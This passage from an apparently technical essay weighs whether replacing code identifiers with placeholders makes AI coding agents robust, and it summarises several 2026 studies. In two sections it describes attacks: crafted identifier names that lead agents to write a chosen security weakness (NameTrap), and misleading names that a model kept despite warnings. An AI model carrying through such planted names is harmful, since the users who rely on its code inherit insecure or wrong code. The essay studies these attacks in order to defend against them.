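Drăgoi thinks renaming probably did the agents little harm because they can run the code and its tests and correct their mistakes. But he didn't test them without this feedback, and the new names were still informative. GPT-5 mini had chosen plausible replacements close in meaning to the originals, and an agent could search the code for any name in the updated task description. The tool had also renamed identifiers only in files near the correct fix, so much of each project kept its familiar names. The study therefore shows that these agents cope well with synonyms, which is much easier than coping with meaningless names such as `VAR1`.

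Tests could make up for some of the information lost when placeholders replace names. The output of a failing test often lists the functions that were running when the error occurred, which can lead an agent to the right file even if the names are meaningless. The agent can also run the tests to check its fix. But it can't use them to learn what an untested function is for or to check whether a summary of the code is right.

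Tests can also depend on names. The code didn't compile in 78 of Drăgoi's runs, and in 46 of these the agent had given a new class or method a different name from the one specified in the instructions. These failures were about equally common with and without rewriting. An agent that sees only placeholders would need a tool to translate required names to and from placeholders.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that agents solved fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real projects, when four levels of rewriting were applied together. The share solved on the first attempt fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 56.7% to 42.3% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents took more actions and used more text, but this extra exploration did not make up for the changes.

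These drops come from all four levels together, so they don't measure the effect of renaming alone. The study attributes them partly to the models' familiarity with the original repositories. SWE-bench is well known, so its original code may well give models an advantage they wouldn't have on a private project. Counting solved tasks also reveals failures that a percentage of passing tests can hide.

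### Agents and crafted names

An agent can finish its task, pass the tests and still write insecure code. In *NameTrap*, six agents, all running on Qwen-3.5-27B, filled in missing code in Python files. On average, the new code contained the targeted security weakness in 6.6% of cases when the files had neutral names and in 31.1% when the names were crafted to encourage that weakness.

The researchers kept only files for which ten attempts with the original names produced no such weakness. The rate for those names was therefore zero from the start, so the 6.6% doesn't show that neutral names are worse. The comparison with crafted names is more informative. Canonicalizing every renamed identifier would block this attack.

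There seem to be no published tests of placeholders on the strongest models of late 2026. The models behind Drăgoi's agents now have successors, and several of those in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* are small, inexpensive versions. Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect predictions on renamed functions suggest that stronger models may lose less accuracy, but those functions were short, and the model didn't have to navigate a repository.

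### Putting names back before the model reads the code

After anonymizing the code, a tool could also have a model guess a descriptive name for each placeholder, then write those names into the program. If this naming step is deterministic, alpha-equivalent programs still reach the main model as the same text, because the step starts from the same canonical form. This is inferred from the definition of invariance, not from an experiment, and it holds however poor the guesses are. If the naming model samples its answers, the step isn't deterministic, so the tool would have to store one set of names per canonical form, as with the descriptions in code search.

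If N reads the original program instead, the guarantee no longer holds, because an attacker who renames `total` may change N's guesses and so change the main model's input. The guarantee also requires anonymizing any other files before N reads them for context.

The guessed names can't add information, because everything in them comes from the canonical form or from what N learned in training. The best possible accuracy on the getters stays at 60%, since N has to give `width` and `height` the same name. But familiar words might help a model that handles placeholders badly. For the tax function, N might produce `scaled_sum(values, rate)`, which is accurate but doesn't mention money. It might also produce `total_price(prices, tax_rate)`, or a wrong name that would mislead the main model under every renaming.

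In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can recover the original names in Java code that has been through an obfuscator, a tool that replaces names to make code harder to understand. They used 51 recent projects and three obfuscators, and told the models which class, method and field names to recover. This setup also fits anonymized code, because an anonymizing tool can list the names it has replaced. The table shows the percentage of names the models recovered exactly.

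| Code available to the model | Qwen3-30B | OLMo 3.1-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 5.67 | 4.63 | 9.86 |
| With an outline of its class | 7.49 | 6.32 | 13.50 |
| With the whole class | 8.35 | 6.47 | 15.77 |
| With direct callers and called methods too | 8.42 | 6.46 | 16.42 |

Field names were the easiest to recover. When the tool also retrieved relevant code from the rest of the repository, the July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three models, got 32.93% of field names, 13.26% of class names and 10.43% of method names exactly right. It may have memorized some of these names in training, since DeepSeek hasn't published when its training data end.

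The guesses are more useful than the exact-match rate suggests. In one example, Qwen proposed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, which would help a reader almost as much as the original names. BERTScore gives credit for similar names, and DeepSeek's best result on it was 60.4. But an older tool that recovered no name exactly scored 44.6, so a tool can get most of DeepSeek's score without guessing well.

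Queyrut and colleagues also set one of the obfuscators to keep the names of local variables, which gave the models some help that a stricter tool would remove. The models could also give the same field different names in different places, whereas N would have to use one name throughout.

Accuracy at naming variables varies widely. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* cites up to 84.15% exact matches for VarBERT, a system that names variables in decompiled code. In *REBENCH*, the best F1 for variable names on 64-bit desktop programs was 0.21 without compiler optimization and about 0.06 with it. *REBENCH* tested older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen3, and compiled programs are harder to read than anonymized source code, but 84% is still clearly not typical.

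Accurately guessed names can help people understand code. In a user study of VarBERT that Queyrut and colleagues describe, participants' comprehension scores rose from 55.49% to 66.67% with recovered names. But the study used only functions in which VarBERT had recovered at least 75% of the variable names correctly.

Shen and colleagues ran a Face/Off experiment that gives a rough idea of how imperfect names affect a model. They swapped the names within each program, so that the right words were attached to the wrong identifiers. GPT-3.5's summaries scored 16.88 with swapped names and 14.97 with placeholders. In code completion, however, swapped names could do harm. When `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation` were swapped in one function, GPT-3.5 returned the variable now called `mean_absolute_deviation`, which held only the mean. Guessed names might therefore help with summaries even when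 they are partly wrong, but be risky when the model has to write code.

### When the original names stay visible

It may not be safe to show N the original names, even with an instruction to correct any that don't fit. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested something close to this with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. He gave it obfuscated JavaScript programs that contained wrong names and asked it to reconstruct readable code. In a physics simulation, for example, the force that pushes objects apart was named `attraction`, and the factor that slows them down was named `amplification`.

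The model kept both wrong names in all 12 runs with four different prompts. One prompt included an instruction to check that each name matched the mathematics, and another included a warning that the names might be adversarial. Even so, in 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the model kept a wrong name but described the actual operation correctly in a comment or explanation.

Changing the task worked better than adding warnings. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked the model to implement the program from scratch, `attraction` remained in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. Asking it to rewrite the code with correct names was less effective, and `attraction` remained in four of five runs. In a second program, which finds the shortest path on a map, all five implementations written from scratch had correct names.

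This is a small case study by one person, who designed the programs and scored the comments himself, knowing which names were wrong. In his exploratory tests on readable code, the model corrected every wrong name, so the problem may depend on how hard the code is to follow. The results still suggest that instructions are a poor substitute for removing the names. Even with the most successful prompt, the model kept one wrong name, and it could not have copied a name like `attraction` if the name had been removed from its input.

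Ordinary anonymization would not remove the name in this case, because the obfuscator had stored it in a table of strings, which renaming tools normally leave unchanged.
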